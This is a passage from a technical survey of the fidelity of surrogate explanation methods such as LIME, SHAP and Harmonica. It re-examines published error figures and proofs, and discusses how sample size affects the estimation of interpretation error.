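The gap also depends on the readable class V. If we add the products of two features to V, the unavoidable part of the error falls to zero, and the linear-part surrogate's gap rises from 0 to 0.088 even though its error stays the same. A truthful gap therefore means little unless we know which readable class was used.

The sum over C equals the gap only if g has no terms outside C. The one-flip surrogate has a constant term. If C contained only x₁, x₂ and x₃, the sum would be 0.119, but the squared error exceeds the unavoidable part by 0.150. The difference of 0.031 is the square of the constant.

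### Harmonica

Under the uniform measure, then, the best consistent explanation keeps f's own coefficients on the readable terms. Computing these exactly would require querying f on all 2ⁿ strings, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from a sample with an algorithm called Harmonica. Hazan, Klivans and Yuan (2017) introduced Harmonica in *Hyperparameter Optimization* to choose settings for training a neural network. Each string stood for a combination of settings, and f was the resulting test error. They fitted a simple polynomial to f and searched it for good settings.

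The version for explanations has four steps:

1. Choose the set C of readable Fourier terms, for example all products of up to three features.
2. Draw T strings uniformly at random and record f on each of them.
3. Find the coefficients α_S that minimise Σᵢ ( Σ_S α_S χ_S(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ) )² + λ Σ_S |α_S|, where i runs over the sampled strings and S over the terms in C.
4. Output the polynomial g(x) = Σ_S α_S χ_S(x).

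The original algorithm fits all terms up to a fixed degree and then keeps only the largest coefficients. Zhang and colleagues allow any set C and keep the whole polynomial.

The penalty λ Σ|α_S| makes the explanation shorter by setting small coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the large ones. Suppose that the sample contains each of the eight strings of the running example exactly once. The fit then moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/16, and removes any that would cross it. With λ = 1 and linear terms only, Harmonica returns

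g(x) = 0.438x₁ − 0.271x₂ + 0.188x₃

with a truthful gap of 3 × (1/16)² = 0.012. With λ = 0 it returns the linear-part surrogate. So Harmonica is only approximately truthful, and the penalty is one reason. The other is that a real sample represents the full set of strings imperfectly.

Both papers prove a guarantee for the case where the squared distance from f to the readable class is at most ε/4 and the absolute values of f's coefficients sum to at most s. Ignoring further logarithmic factors, a sample proportional to (s²/ε) × log |C| is then enough to bring the error below a target set by ε. Zhang and colleagues state the target as an interpretation error of at most ε, but their proof bounds the squared error by ε. The p = 2 error is therefore at most √ε, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires ε = 0.01.

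The sample grows slowly with the number of features. Doubling n from 20 to 40 raises the number of products of up to three features (including the constant) from 1,351 to 10,701, but the logarithm of that number grows by only 29%. The number of strings grows by a factor of a million. The algorithm still has to fit a coefficient for every term in C, so its running time grows with |C| itself.

The condition on f is strict. In the running example, with a linear readable class, the unavoidable part is 0.088, so ε must be at least 0.353. The theorem then guarantees only an error below 0.594, and all three surrogates already have errors lower than that. Zhang and colleagues reply that a function far from sparse is difficult to interpret by any method. This is plausible, but it means the guarantee is informative only for models that a readable function already fits well.

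They also describe a simpler alternative, the low-degree algorithm, which estimates each coefficient separately by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over the sample. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1 and the 1,351 terms above, 8,718 samples are enough to estimate every coefficient to within 0.05 with 95% probability. But the squares of these errors add up, so if all 1,351 coefficients were off by the full 0.05, the truthful gap would be 3.4, more than the squared error of an explanation that always returns zero.

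### Using several surrogates

A surrogate that has to cover fewer inputs can fit them better. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) includes a lemma that bounds the average error of local explanations by the error of a global one. When the neighbourhoods divide up the inputs, this holds because the global surrogate is also a candidate in each neighbourhood, so the best local surrogate there is at least as good. The paper also shows that, for functions that change at a limited rate, the complexity a global explanation needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. For a fixed number of features, a local explanation's complexity grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

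Zhang and colleagues use this in a version called Harmonica-anchor, which picks k strings at random as anchors, assigns each sampled string to the nearest anchor, and fits a separate polynomial to each group. To answer a question about a variant of the input, the user uses the surrogate fitted for the nearest anchor. In the running example, anchors at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) give the two halves described earlier. Without a penalty, the fits are the two opposite one-flip surrogates, which together reproduce f exactly.

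Zhang and colleagues measure the inconsistency of such a set by log k. This measure is zero for a single surrogate and, with logarithms to base 2, equals n if every string has its own surrogate. It ignores how much the surrogates differ, so two almost identical explanations score the same as two that contradict each other. A further version, Harmonica-anchor-constrained, therefore fits all k polynomials together and penalises the distance of each one's coefficients from their average.

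Matching an arbitrary model exactly would take a very large k. A photograph with 16 patches has 65,536 variants, and a model could give each of them an unrelated output. A linear surrogate has only 17 coefficients, so if the regions are fixed in advance, matching every possible model would take at least 3,856 linear surrogates. With products of up to three patches, each surrogate has 697 coefficients, and at least 95 surrogates would still be needed.

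Real models have more structure than this worst case. *ExplainReduce* (2025) starts from a large set of local surrogates and selects a few to represent the whole model. On the datasets shown, as few as five surrogates had fidelity close to or above that of the full set of 500. More local models can cover more of the function, but the paper argues for a small set because people find many models harder to understand, just as they do a large surrogate.

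### Error against disagreement

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about what a set of local surrogates must give up. Divide the strings into separate regions X₁, …, X_N, each with its own surrogate gᵢ, and let ḡ be the average of the surrogates. For any function h, define its size on one region as

‖h‖ᵢ = √( Σ h(x)² / 2ⁿ ), with the sum over the strings x in Xᵢ

Each string keeps its weight of 1/2ⁿ from the full set. The total error is the sum of ‖f − gᵢ‖ᵢ over the regions, and the total disagreement is the sum of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖ᵢ. On each region, the triangle inequality gives

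‖f − gᵢ‖ᵢ + ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖ᵢ ≥ ‖f − ḡ‖ᵢ

Adding up the regions shows that total error plus total disagreement is at least Σᵢ ‖f − ḡ‖ᵢ. This part of the proof is correct. (The appendix precedes it with an equation that treats the size of a function on one region as equal to its size on all strings. That is false in general, but the argument doesn't need it.)

The theorem then continues with a bound that doesn't depend on the chosen surrogates. Let g† be the single readable function with the lowest error over all strings. Zhang and colleagues state, without a proof in the appendix, that

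Σᵢ ‖f − ḡ‖ᵢ ≥ Σᵢ ‖f − g†‖ᵢ = I₂(f, g†)

The equality is wrong because squared errors add across regions but their square roots don't. In the running example, g† is the linear-part surrogate, with a squared error of 0.0882. Half of this comes from the strings around (1, 1, 1) and half from those around (−1, −1, −1). The square root of each half is 0.210, so the regional errors add up to 0.420, but I₂(f, g†) is 0.297.

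The inequality before it can fail too, since g† minimises the sum of the squares and not the sum of the roots. To see this, let one region contain only (1, 1, 1) and the other region the remaining seven strings. For the linear-part surrogate, the two sizes add up to 0.353. Now consider

g(x) = −0.044 + 0.456x₁ − 0.377x₂ + 0.206x₃

This function matches f at (1, 1, 1), and its error on the other region is 0.310. If we use it for both regions, the explanations agree and the total error is 0.310, below the supposed minimum of 0.353.

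The final bound survives by another route. For non-negative numbers, the sum is never less than the root of the sum of squares. Hence

Σᵢ ‖f − ḡ‖ᵢ ≥ √( Σᵢ ‖f − ḡ‖ᵢ² ) = I₂(f, ḡ) ≥ I₂(f, g†)

The last step holds because g† has the lowest error of all readable functions, and ḡ is one of them. So total error plus total disagreement is at least I₂(f, g†), as Zhang and colleagues claim. This repair requires the average of readable functions to be readable too. That is true of linear functions, but the average of two small decision trees may not be a small decision tree.

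With the two halves of the running example as regions, different pairs of surrogates give these totals:

| Surrogates for the two halves | Total error | Total disagreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-part on both | 0.420 | 0 | 0.420 |
| SHAP's surrogates for (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.488 |
| The two opposite one-flip surrogates | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| The one-flip surrogate for (1, 1, 1) on both | 0.488 | 0 | 0.488 |

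All the sums are above the bound of 0.297, and the lowest sum that any pair of linear surrogates can reach on these regions is 0.420. The opposite one-flip surrogates have zero error, but they disagree more than any other pair in the table.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reducing the total error typically requires more disagreement, unless f is already close to a readable function. The theorem supports this only for surrogates whose sum is already as low as possible. Other surrogates can reduce their total error without more disagreement. Raising both of SHAP's surrogates by 0.088 lowers their total error from 0.244 to 0.210 and leaves the disagreement unchanged. Replacing the one-flip surrogate with the linear part on both halves lowers the error from 0.488 to 0.420, still with no disagreement.

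The total disagreement of 0.488 also does not show that the opposite one-flip surrogates disagree mainly about feature 2, which a user would notice first. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a survey of models that adapt to their context, recommends reporting how the neighbourhood was chosen, the share of test cases where the local fit is acceptable, and where the local and global explanations disagree. For the one-flip surrogate at (1, 1, 1), this would mean reporting that it is exact up to radius 1, which covers half of the strings, and that its coefficient for feature 2 is twice the one in the best global linear surrogate.

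## How large is the error of existing explanation methods?

Zhang and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on two datasets of film reviews and one of photographs. For the reviews, they trained a convolutional network to estimate the probability that a review is favourable, and it reached a test accuracy of 85.6%. They removed words from the single sentences in SST-2 and whole sentences from the full reviews in IMDb. For the photographs, they used ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, on 1,000 random images from ImageNet. They cut each image into 16 regions and explained the network's output for the class it rated most probable. These networks are small by 2026 standards.

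LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give linear surrogates. Integrated Hessians (an extension of Integrated Gradients) and the Shapley Taylor index and Faith-Shap (two extensions of Shapley values) also have terms for pairs of features. The last two methods are versions of Harmonica, the regression on Fourier terms, with products of up to two features (second order) or three (third order). Their errors at p = 2 were as follows:

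| Method | IMDb, radius 1 | IMDb, all variants | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, second order | 0.0225 | 0.0515 | 0.1290 | 0.1693 |
| Harmonica, third order | 0.0175 | 0.0481 | 0.1048 | 0.1566 |
| LIME | 0.0624 | 0.0892 | 0.2422 | 0.3261 |
| SHAP | 0.0849 | 0.1671 | 0.1197 | 0.3115 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1228 | 0.2071 | 0.2322 | 0.5113 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.1178 | 0.2319 | 1.3681 | 3.2139 |
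| Shapley Taylor | 0.0444 | 0.0743 | 0.1337 | 0.2274 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.0395 | 0.0744 | 0.1238 | 0.2099 |

On IMDb the output is a probability, so over all variants LIME is typically off by 9 percentage points and SHAP by 17. LIME is off by 0.1 or more on 20% of the variants, SHAP on 58%, and second-order Harmonica on 6%. On SST-2 the errors over all variants are higher for every method, ranging from 0.092 for third-order Harmonica to 0.287 for Integrated Gradients.

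The errors on ImageNet are even larger. Even third-order Harmonica is off by 0.1 or more on half of the variants. If the output here is also a probability, a surrogate that always returned 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians both have errors above 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues note that Harmonica leads on ImageNet only beyond radius 1. At radius 1, SHAP and Faith-Shap have lower errors than second-order Harmonica. Third-order Harmonica has the lowest error at p = 2, but at p = 1 SHAP is slightly ahead (0.087 against 0.088). On two other image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG16, SHAP has the lowest error at radius 1 for p = 2 as well. SHAP is exact at the original image, which probably helps it on nearby variants. Its error grows by a factor of 2.6 between radius 1 and the full set of variants, while LIME's grows by a factor of 1.3.

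### "31.8 times lower"

The abstract reports an interpretation error up to 31.8 times lower than that of other methods. This figure comes from ImageNet at radius 1, where Harmonica-anchor with nine anchors has an error of 0.0430 and Integrated Hessians has an error of 1.3681. The main text gives Integrated Gradients as the comparison, but its error is only 5.4 times that of Harmonica-anchor. SHAP, the most accurate of the other methods at this radius, has an error 2.8 times that of Harmonica-anchor.

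Harmonica-anchor also uses nine surrogates. With 16 regions and terms for pairs, each surrogate has 137 coefficients, so the whole explanation has 1,233, while a linear surrogate has 17. A single third-order Harmonica surrogate has an error 12% lower than SHAP's.

The extra surrogates help mostly near the original input. On ImageNet, going from one second-order surrogate to three lowers the error from 0.129 to 0.057 at radius 1, but only from 0.169 to 0.149 over all variants. Penalizing disagreement between the surrogates removes some of the gain. On SST-2, the strongest penalty raises the error of a set of five from 0.081 to 0.088 over all variants, still below the 0.099 of a single surrogate.

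### What the comparison favours

Unlike LIME and SHAP, Harmonica uses surrogates with interaction terms. The experiments on real networks include only second- and third-order Harmonica, so they don't show how much of its lead comes from the interaction terms and how much from its fitting method. A first-order version, which has no interaction terms, would have separated the two effects.

Harmonica also minimises the quantity that the experiment measures. Apart from the effects of its penalty and sampling error, no second-order method can have a lower error than second-order Harmonica at p = 2 and full radius. Its lead over Faith-Shap there therefore follows from the mathematics, and the experiment adds only the size of that lead (0.169 against 0.210 on ImageNet).

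*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, explains that LIME and the regression form of SHAP each minimise a squared error under their own kernel. The test therefore evaluates them using a measure they were not fitted to, and the ImageNet results suggest that this matters. SHAP's average error over all variants is lower than LIME's, and the best linear surrogate's error can be no higher than SHAP's. LIME's average error was therefore at least 0.015 above the lowest a linear function could achieve, because of its kernel, penalty or sampling.

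Most of the rival methods return weights for features or pairs of features, so Zhang and colleagues had to convert these into surrogates themselves, using the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and the output for a fully masked input as the constant term. Other conversions would give different errors, just as the two ways of coding an absent feature did for the Shapley surrogate.

The paper's own test on the three-feature function of the running example shows a similar problem. Second-order Harmonica, Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap all recover the function exactly. The older Shapley interaction index gets all eight strings wrong, with an error of 0.228. Its listed outputs correspond to pair coefficients half the size of the true ones. With full-sized pair coefficients, the error would be 0.173. The very large errors of Integrated Hessians may also come as much from the conversion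 as from the weights.

The running times are also hard to compare, because the Harmonica code queried the network in parallel while the LIME code queried it sequentially. On SST-2, with 2,000 samples each, second-order Harmonica took 225 seconds and LIME took 1,499.

### Baselines and regions

The choice of baseline changes the errors more than the choice of method often does. These are the p = 2 errors on ImageNet when removed regions take the average pixel value or a blurred version of the image:

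| Method | Average pixels, radius 1 | Average pixels, all variants | Blurred, radius 1 | Blurred, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonica, third order | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| LIME | 0.221 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.039 |
| SHAP | 0.102 | 0.236 | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.629 | 1.412 | 0.027 | 0.072 |

Even Integrated Hessians has a lower error with blurring than third-order Harmonica has with average pixels. At radius 1, Integrated Hessians has 13 times the error of third-order Harmonica in the main experiment, 6.2 times with average pixels and 1.3 times with blurring. Over all variants, SHAP has a lower error than LIME with average pixels but a higher one with blurring.

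The errors may be lower with blurring only because f varies less between variants, and the tables do not show how much it varies. Harmonica's error of 0.022 would correspond to an R² of 0.81 if f's output had a standard deviation of 0.05, but only 0.46 if the standard deviation were 0.03.

The error also depends on the number of regions in each image. With 10 regions per image instead of 16, third-order Harmonica's error over all variants was 0.118, Faith-Shap's 0.181 and LIME's 0.305. On photographs from another dataset, MS-COCO, third-order Harmonica's error was 0.024 and SHAP's 0.204. The MS-COCO errors barely change beyond radius 4, which suggests that most of those photographs had only a few regions. Having fewer regions makes Harmonica's task easier, since a third-order polynomial can match any function of three regions exactly.

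*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines this choice for LIME on scanned documents, measuring fidelity by R². The usual photo segmentation algorithms break text and layout into many irregular pieces. Regions that follow the document's layout are often fewer, and LIME can estimate their weights more reliably. Segmentation affected agreement between repeated runs of LIME more than any other setting tested.

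### The published truthful gaps

Zhang and colleagues also report truthful gaps, the part of the squared error that a better surrogate from the same readable class could avoid. If g has only readable terms, the gap is the sum of the squares, Σ d_S², where d_S is the difference between f's and g's coefficients for a readable term S. In the appendix, they equate this with the square of the sum, (Σ d_S)², and estimate that instead.

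For the one-flip surrogate with a linear readable class, the differences are −0.176 for the constant and 0.033, 0.343 and −0.024 for the three features. Their squares sum to 0.150. The differences sum to 0.176, whose square is 0.031.

The formula can also miss a gap completely. Swap the coefficients of the first two features in the linear-part surrogate:

g(x) = −x₁/3 + x₂/2 + x₃/4

This explanation gets the direction of both features wrong. Its differences from f are 0.833 and −0.833, which cancel, so the formula gives a gap of zero when the true gap is 1.389.

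This happens because every entry of the string is +1 at the original input, so every Fourier term equals 1 and Σ d_S is the difference at that input between the best readable function and g. The formula therefore compares the two functions at only one string, and it gives the same score to every readable surrogate that is efficient at the original input. The Shapley and one-flip surrogates both get 0.031, although their true gaps are 0.030 and 0.150.

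A truthful gap cannot exceed the squared error over all variants, but all 16 published gaps in the main table do. On IMDb, for example, third-order Harmonica has a gap of 0.174 and a squared error of about 0.0023. Sampling noise probably contributes to the excess, because the square of a noisy average is too high on average.

The published gaps also rank the methods unreliably. On IMDb, Faith-Shap has the largest gap of the eight methods, 15.5, although its error over all variants is lower than that of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians. For any one input, the gap and the p = 2 error must rank these surrogates in the same order, because they all belong to the readable class used in the table. Averaging over inputs is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The ordinary errors are a better guide to which methods are more truthful.

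### Language models

Since 2025, researchers have made similar measurements on language models, with much longer inputs. *ProxySPEX* scores its surrogates by R² on 1,000 test maskings per input. It fits each surrogate using 2 to 8 times n log₂ n maskings, where n is the number of features in the input, or about 1,300 to 5,300 maskings for 100 words. Even with few maskings, its R² is higher than that of LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It also keeps improving as maskings are added, after LASSO has stopped.

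LASSO levels off because a linear surrogate can't represent interactions, however much data it has. The comparison with LASSO is also close to the control that the Harmonica experiments lacked, since both methods fit the model's outputs on masked inputs and differ mainly in whether they allow interactions.

Kang and colleagues found that on inputs too long for the older interaction indices, their sparse surrogates were significantly more faithful than linear ones on all three of their datasets. On shorter inputs, the best older indices did about as well as the sparse surrogates. The older indices calculate a value for every possible interaction up to a chosen size, so their running time grows rapidly with the length of the input. For a text of 128 sentences, there are about 350,000 interactions of up to three sentences.

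*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses surrogates built from AND and OR rules, such as an effect that occurs only if several words are all present. The paper proves that such a surrogate can match a language model's output on all 2ⁿ maskings, but any function can be matched this way, because the surrogate has a free coefficient for every subset of words. The more useful test in the paper keeps only the strongest interactions and compares the resulting outputs with the model's over all the maskings. Most of the interactions had negligible effects, so a short list could replace the full one.

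### Non-linear surrogates for tables of numbers

For tabular data, several recent methods keep LIME's general approach but replace its linear function. HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, uses splines, which join straight segments at chosen points and can include interactions. They tested it on five datasets of 9 to 32 features, using three kinds of classifier and six neighbourhood widths. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that fits a linear function to samples drawn directly from the neighbourhood.

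On average, LEMON's p = 2 error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. LEMON changes only the sampling, not the surrogate, so better sampling accounts for most of the improvement. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, which is a fairer estimate of what the splines add than the 65% figure. Like Harmonica, LEMON and HF-LIME have an advantage because the test points come from the same distribution as their training samples.

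For a random forest on the diabetes dataset in the narrowest neighbourhood, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. LEMON had a lower error than HF-LIME in only 2 of the 90 combinations of dataset, classifier and width. One of these was a neural network on the breast cancer data at LIME's default width, where the error was 0.228 for LEMON and 0.287 for HF-LIME.

Widening the neighbourhood sometimes reduced the error. For a naive Bayes classifier on the breast cancer data, LEMON's error was 0.263 at width 1 and 0.001 at the default width of 4.2. The classifier probably gives nearly all points in the wider neighbourhood the same probability, so a constant would fit almost as well as LEMON's explanation.

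*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares three surrogates for a neural network with four hidden layers, on eight datasets. A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary decision tree, then replaces its yes-or-no splits with gradual ones and adjusts them by gradient descent. Four of the datasets show how much the R² varied:

| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
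| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had the highest R² on seven of the eight datasets. On California Housing, replacing the linear surrogate with a neural tree reduces the p = 2 error from 84% to 20% of the output's standard deviation, though an ordinary tree achieves most of that reduction. On Ames Housing the linear surrogate was the best of the three, so a more flexible class of readable models does not guarantee a lower error.

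The neural trees are also harder to use as explanations. Their splits are gradual, so several leaves can contribute to one prediction, and following a single path through the tree does not reproduce the output exactly. The explanations also vary more between runs. On the Digits data, the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same input was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear surrogate.

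*SymTorch* (2026) tests SLIME, a version of LIME that fits a symbolic formula, on five inputs from each of eight tabular datasets. SLIME approximated the networks much more closely than LIME did. The score for the two regression datasets is a weighted squared error over the neighbourhood. The score for the six classification datasets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the explained input alone, which does not measure how well the formula predicts the effect of changing that input.

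### A lower error by missing the explained input

Koriche and colleagues tested the effect of requiring a surrogate to be exact at the explained input. They trained neural networks on 16 datasets, half for classification and half for regression, and explained 10 predictions on each. The inputs had 12 to 1,652 yes-or-no features, and each surrogate could have at most five non-zero coefficients. Each method received the same 5,000 variants of the explained input, generated by flipping each feature with a 27% chance.

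Two of their methods search only among surrogates that are efficient at the input. One uses an exact solver with a 120-second limit, and the other uses an approximation that took less than 0.15 seconds per task. Their errors were nearly identical. LIME also used at most five coefficients, but its surrogate differed from f at the explained input in all 160 tasks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on another. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the difference was above 1, which is more than half the distance between the two classes.

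Their "fidelity error" is a quarter of the mean squared gap. With outputs between −1 and 1, its square root is the p = 2 error as a share of the full output range. The table shows it on fresh samples for five of the datasets, along with a second score that they call relevance error:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
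|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

On California Housing, both methods are typically off by about 14% of the output range. The classification errors are much larger. For a classifier with outputs of −1 and 1, a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a fidelity error of 0.25. The solver's error of 0.227 on Nomao is therefore only slightly better than having no explanation, possibly because five coefficients are too few for that network.

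LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver, though it did slightly worse in 56 of the 160 tasks. Its relative advantage was strongly correlated with how far it missed f at the input (r = 0.92). Koriche and colleagues conclude that LIME gains by ignoring the requirement to be exact. This must be right where the solver proved its answer optimal, because no efficient surrogate within the limits has a lower error on those samples. But on the six largest datasets the solver proved this in only 2 of the 60 tasks, so in the other 58 LIME might also have chosen better features.

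The running example has the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Requiring a linear surrogate to match f at (1, 1, 1) raises the lowest possible error over all eight strings from 0.297 to 0.310. A user who mainly wants to understand the prediction for (1, 1, 1) might well accept the extra 0.013.

Relevance error measures how much f differs between the original input and the variants to which the surrogate gives exactly the same score. For a classifier, it is the share of those variants that f puts in the other class. LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. More data did not help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods had lower relevance errors with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

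They attribute this to LIME's mismatch at the explained input, but the mismatch cannot be the direct cause. Adding a constant to LIME's surrogate would make it exact at that input without changing which variants get the same score as the input, so the relevance error would stay the same. Unless the effects of different features happen to cancel, those variants are the ones that keep all the selected features unchanged, so the relevance error depends only on which features the surrogate uses. Requiring exactness must therefore help by leading the fit to choose different features.

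## How accurately can the error be estimated from samples?

To calculate an interpretation error exactly, we need the output of f on every input in the support of μ. A text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ maskings, so any published error for such a text is an estimate. To make one, draw m inputs x₁, …, x_m at random from μ, query f on each, and compute

( (1/m) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of samples. If |f − g|ᵖ always lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average over m samples misses the true average by t or more is at most 2e^(−2mt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives m = ln(40)/(2t²), which is 18,445 samples for t = 0.01. The formula does not depend on the number of features, so the same number of samples is enough whether the features are 20 words or 2,000.

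A margin of 0.01 in the mean squared error may still be too coarse when the error is small. If the true mean squared error is 0.01, the estimate can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.02, so an interpretation error of 0.1 could be estimated as anything from 0 to 0.141. If the true mean squared error is 0.25, the same margin puts the estimated interpretation error between 0.490 and 0.510.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it uses only the range of the values. Values between 0 and 1 that average 0.01 have a variance of at most 0.0099, so with 18,445 samples the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.0014. A margin of 0.001 requires 1.84 million samples under Hoeffding's inequality and 38,000 under the normal approximation. But the approximation fails if a few rare, large gaps make up most of the average, since the sample may contain none of them.

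The number of samples needed also depends on the range of the squared gaps. A linear surrogate of a probability can return values below 0 or above 1, so its squared gaps from the model can exceed 1. If they can reach 4, Hoeffding's inequality requires 16 times as many samples as when they are at most 1.

### Rare disagreements

Suppose that f and g disagree on inputs with total weight d. A sample of m inputs includes none of these with probability (1 − d)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−dm). For a 95% chance of including at least one, m must be about 3/d, or about 3,000 if f and g disagree on one input in a thousand.

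In the earlier example with 20 features, where f and a linear function differ at a single string, finding that string by random sampling would take about 3.1 million draws. This is about three times the number of strings, so checking them all would take less computation.

Sampling alone cannot certify the largest gap between f and g, because f could return anything on a string that nobody has queried. The largest gap in a sample of m inputs is only a lower bound, though we can conclude with 95% confidence that inputs with a larger gap have a total weight of at most about 3/m. With 1,000 samples and no disagreement, up to 0.3% of the weight could lie on inputs where f and g differ. If the gap were 1 on all of that 0.3%, the error would be 0.055 at p = 2 and 0.56 at p = 10. The error is therefore much harder to estimate when p is high. Assumptions about f can help, such as a limit on its number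 of Fourier terms, but an auditor would need a reason to believe them.

### Samples used twice

These calculations assume that g was fixed before sampling. If a surrogate is scored on the perturbations it was fitted to, its measured error will be too low. In the running example, if the sample consists of (1, 1, 1) and the three strings that differ from it in one place, least squares returns the one-flip surrogate, whose error is 0 on the sample and 0.488 over all eight strings. The linear-part surrogate has a larger error on this sample, although its error over all eight strings is smaller.

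Fitting k coefficients to m uniformly drawn strings lowers the squared error on those strings by a fraction of roughly k/m, and raises it on new strings by a similar fraction. The effect is smaller when there are many more strings than coefficients. With 101 coefficients and 500 strings, each change is about 20%.

Han and colleagues recommend the standard machine learning remedy of splitting the perturbations into three sets: one for fitting the surrogate, one for choosing settings such as the penalty, and one for the final score. They knew of no implementation of LIME that did this. The third set must also not be used to choose between surrogates. If an engineer scores ten surrogates on the same set and reports the best, the sample size needed for a margin of 0.01 rises from 18,445 to 29,957.

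The error can be bounded without held-out samples, but the guarantee has to cover every surrogate that the fit might have returned. For a classifier with a yes-or-no output, if f and g agree on all 300 inputs in a held-out sample, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most 1% of the weight. If the sample was also used to pick g from a million candidate trees, the same conclusion would require agreement on 1,681 inputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses a bound of this type that allows a few disagreements on the sample, for trees that imitate language models.

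### Samples that hardly count

LIME draws variants of the input uniformly and then gives the distant ones less weight. Han and colleagues interpret this as importance sampling, which weights draws from one distribution to estimate an average over another. The method is valid, but most of the draws may carry almost no weight. A common way to measure this problem is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of draw i. It equals the number of draws, m, if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single draw has nearly all the weight.

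For 10,000 uniform draws with 16 features and weights proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the number of removed features, the effective sizes are roughly as follows:

| σ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.056 (LIME's default for tables) | 9,900 |
| 1 | 450 |
| 2 | 7 |

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes a more extreme case for photographs. It writes LIME's weight as exp(−h/w²) with a default width w of 0.25, so σ is 16. With 20 image regions, a variant has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ if it lacks half of them and about 10⁻⁷ if it lacks just one. Only 2 in 100,000 uniform draws lack at most one region. With weights this small, the penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pulls the explanation towards zero. In the paper's example, two runs, each with 16,384 samples, selected sets of regions with an overlap score below 0.4, where 1 means identical.

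This collapse depends on how the kernel measures distance. With the cosine distance between the strings and the same width, a variant missing half the regions would keep a quarter of the original's weight.

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing samples directly from the weighted distribution, so that every sample counts equally. With unlimited samples, their method gives the same result as LIME, but it gets close to that result with far fewer samples. *Green LIME* (2025) raises the same issue for tables of numbers, and adds that with so many people using LIME, the wasted queries use up time and energy.

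### From fidelity to relevance

A user may care less about the average gap than about whether similar cases get similar outputs. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose approval is explained by two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. A relevance error of 0.02 means the model would refuse 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions.

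As before, the relevance error R compares f at the explained input x with f at the inputs that get the same score from the surrogate, and the fidelity error F compares f with g over the whole neighbourhood. Both average a quarter of the squared difference. For a surrogate that is exact at x and uses at most k features, Koriche and colleagues prove that

R ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ F

where σ sets how quickly the weights of the neighbourhood decay. To see why, let A be the set of inputs with the same score as x. On A, g(z) = g(x) = f(x), so the two errors average the same quantity there. The fidelity error also includes non-negative terms from outside A, so F is at least R times the probability of A. Finally, A contains every input that leaves the k features unchanged. Each feature stays unchanged with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so these inputs have a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ.

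For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. In the experiments, with σ = 1, the exact solver had a fidelity error of 0.020 on the California Housing data. This bounds the relevance error at 0.096, and the measured value was 0.017. On the Nomao data, the fidelity error of 0.227 gives a bound of 1.09, which is uninformative because a relevance error cannot exceed 1.

The bound holds in one direction only, so a low relevance error does not guarantee a low interpretation error. The Shapley surrogate of the running example gives no other string the same score as (1, 1, 1), so its relevance error is 0, but its interpretation error over all eight strings is 0.344. An explanation that uses every feature can have a relevance error of 0 just because it gives no two inputs the same score.

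Minimising the relevance error directly is hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues prove that it is NP^PP-hard to decide whether there is a sparse linear explanation with a relevance error below a given threshold. Problems in this class combine a search with a count. Here the search is over sets of features, and there are 75 million ways to choose 5 features from 100. The count is over all the inputs that a candidate explanation treats alike. Even for one fixed explanation, it is hard to decide exactly whether the relevance error is below the threshold.

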